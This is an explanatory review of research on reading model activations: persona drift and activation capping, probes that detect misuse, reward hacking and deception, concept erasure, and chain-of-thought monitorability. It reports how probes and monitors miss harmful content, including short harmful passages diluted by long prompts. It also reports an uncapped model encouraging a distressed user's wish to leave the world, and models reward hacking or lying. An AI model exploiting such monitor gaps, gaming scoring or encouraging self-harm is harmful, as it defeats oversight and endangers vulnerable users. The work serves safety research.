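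To see when models drift along this axis, the team had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether the AI was conscious. The latest user message predicted a model's position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but was a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10).

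Distance from the assistant persona is only a rough sign of danger. When a model first played a role and then received a harmful request, its position on the axis correlated with how often it complied at 0.39–0.52, which accounts for 15–27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing a demon complied more often.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes an activation vector h only if its projection onto the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

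h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 2. If the projection is 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5v and raises the projection to 2. Additive steering would shift both activations by the same amount, even though the first is already above τ.

The team applied capping at eight layers of Qwen and 16 layers of Llama, all in the second half of each model. On prompts that ask the model to play a harmful character, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. In one simulated conversation, Llama without capping encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it responded to the signs of distress by suggesting contact with other people.

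These prompts drew harmful answers 65–89% of the time without steering, so after a 60% reduction, between a quarter and a third of them would still do so. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same kinds of tests they report, which may make the results slightly optimistic. None of the three models was a frontier model or used reasoning before answering. Lu and colleagues think their assumption that the assistant corresponds to a single linear direction is probably flawed.

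Fine-tuning also makes the readings harder to interpret. In the study of advice-giving models, one fine-tuned model's answers had shifted only 0.06 standard deviations away from the assistant when the original model processed them, but 0.63 when the fine-tuned model processed them itself. A developer who looked only at the fine-tuned model's activations might conclude that its character had changed, even though its answers had barely shifted when measured with the original model.

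### Probes that look for misuse

Companies already use probes to detect harmful requests. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation. A probe takes far less computation because it reuses activations that the first model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods for a model with 46 layers of 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

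Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built probes to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe has to flag harm while the model is still writing, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange begins with ordinary chemistry, standard training would push the probe to score ordinary chemistry as harmful. To avoid this, they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position in proportion to the exponential of the averaged score. If the averaged scores at two positions are −3 and 2, the weights are 0.7% and 99.3%, so rating the harmless opening as harmless adds little to the training error.

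They tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information. At a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, harmful answers got past the probe in about 1.4% of cases. That was nearly as good as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

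The final system combines them in two stages. The probe checks everything, and the classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe finds suspicious. The table compares its cost and refusals with those of earlier systems:

| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
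| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

During a month of testing on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. For every million exchanges, about 55,000 went to the classifier and 500 were refused. Some of those 500 may have been harmful, so the refusal rate is not the false alarm rate.

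False alarms are hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches all of them but flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it raises 100 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. This problem often doesn't show up in test sets. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), the main test set has 6,282 records of AI agents at work, and 45% of them contain something harmful. On this set, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about three false alarms and more than 2,800 correct ones.

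### Longer texts, newer models and hidden motives

A probe can also lose accuracy when real inputs differ from its training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests did poorly on long prompts when trained on short ones. One reason is that averaging scores across tokens can leave a short harmful passage with almost no effect on the result for a long prompt. If 20 tokens that each score 3 appear among 20 others that each score −1, the average is 1. If they appear among 1,980 such others, the average is −0.96.

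They solved this by taking the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, which is 3 in both cases if the harmful tokens are adjacent. Training on long prompts instead would have cost more than ten times as much. The improved probe monitored about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although these estimates were very uncertain. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

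Changing the model may hurt a probe's performance less than changing the data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to base models from four families, then applied them to chat and reasoning models derived from those base models. The safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before. The cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so most of the old direction's signal can survive.

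The threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. Suppose harmless prompts score between 0 and 1 on the first dataset, harmful ones score between 2 and 3, and the threshold is 1.5. If every score on a second dataset is 2 higher, the harmful prompts still score above the harmless ones, but the probe flags them all. On an independent set of prompts, the probes also flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful, because they were partly detecting a prompt's wording instead of its intent.

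Some of these mistakes may need a more complex readout. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with a linear probe and adds terms that multiply coordinates of the activation vector together. For example, a + b − 2ab computes the XOR of two coordinates, which a linear probe cannot do. The monitor can calculate the extra terms only when the linear result is uncertain, which saves compute on easy cases. In tests on four models, it matched or outperformed small neural networks of the same size.

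A probe for deception is harder to build than one for harmful requests, because people can label a request by reading it, but to label a lie they also need to know what the model represents as true. In Jayabahu's game, where the truth was known, a probe fitted only on honest answers gave almost perfectly reversed readings when the model lied. Cheating on tasks is easier to check than lying. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect the signal in real time. Such a probe can work without evidence that the signal causes the cheating, as long as the two keep occurring together.

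### Erasing what a linear probe can read

Another use of directions is to remove information about a concept, for example so that a model that screens job applicants can't rely on gender. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes an early method, iterative nullspace projection, which fits a linear classifier for the concept, removes the classifier's direction from every activation vector, and repeats these steps until no linear classifier can find the concept.

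*LEACE* (2023) achieves linear guardedness in one step. Under linear guardedness, no linear probe can predict a concept with a lower average loss than it would get by giving the same answer for every input. For a concept with two values, the two groups must have the same mean activation. Many linear maps achieve this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared change.

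In the earlier film review example, the means differed by (2, 1) but the best probe pointed along (1, 0). If the first coordinate of an activation is t above average, LEACE subtracts t/2 × (2, 1). It measures the concept along the probe's direction and removes it along the difference of means. Afterwards, every activation has the same first coordinate, and the two groups have equal means.

Two groups can have the same mean and still differ. Suppose everyone in one group has a value of 0 along some direction, while half of the other group has −1 and half has 1. Both means are 0, so a fitted linear probe gives this direction a weight of zero. But squaring the value separates the groups perfectly, and two neurons can do something similar by computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A later feed-forward layer could therefore recover the concept, even though no single linear readout can.

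*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that a linear classifier with several classes can also leak an erased concept. In the example, if three classes have scores of −2x, 1 and 2x, the first scores highest at x = −1, the second at x = 0 and the third at x = 1. The predicted class therefore reveals the group exactly.

Information can also survive erasure because it cancels out across tasks. Suppose women have a value of 1 and men −1 among nurses, while the signs are reversed among surgeons. If all four groups are the same size, men and women have the same overall mean, but anyone who knows a person's occupation can still infer their gender perfectly from the value. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) found this leakage in biographies labelled with occupation and gender, where most erasure methods passed the overall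 linear test. Nonlinear probes also recovered substantial information after many of them.

Researchers have tried to close these gaps by training a nonlinear network to detect the concept while training an eraser to hide it. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), this training is often unstable and the erasure incomplete. Even the linear guarantee holds only for the examples used to fit the eraser, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, so the concept may still be detectable in new data.

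*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) warns that if a concept lies on a curve that spans several dimensions, erasing it by projection may also remove unrelated information stored in those dimensions. Erasure can also remove information that the task needs. Some methods keep more of this information by giving up guardedness. SPLINCE, a newer method, maintains guardedness while preserving the linear relationship between the activations and the task's labels.

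### Why developers still read the model's reasoning

Most monitors for AI agents are language models that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), their employer, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes trends it found when testing models before their release. Alongside that publication, the institute concluded in December 2026 that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) had written in *Loss of Oversight* that methods that examine a model's internals are a promising backstop but not yet mature enough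 to compensate for losses elsewhere.

Part of the difficulty is that a probe measures one property that someone chose in advance, while a chain of thought can reveal a plan that nobody had thought to look for. The J-lens comes closer, since it turns activations into words without anyone specifying what to look for, but it finds only concepts with one-token names. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that, all else being equal, developers prefer architectures that have to write out long reasoning, until interpretability methods can provide similar insight.
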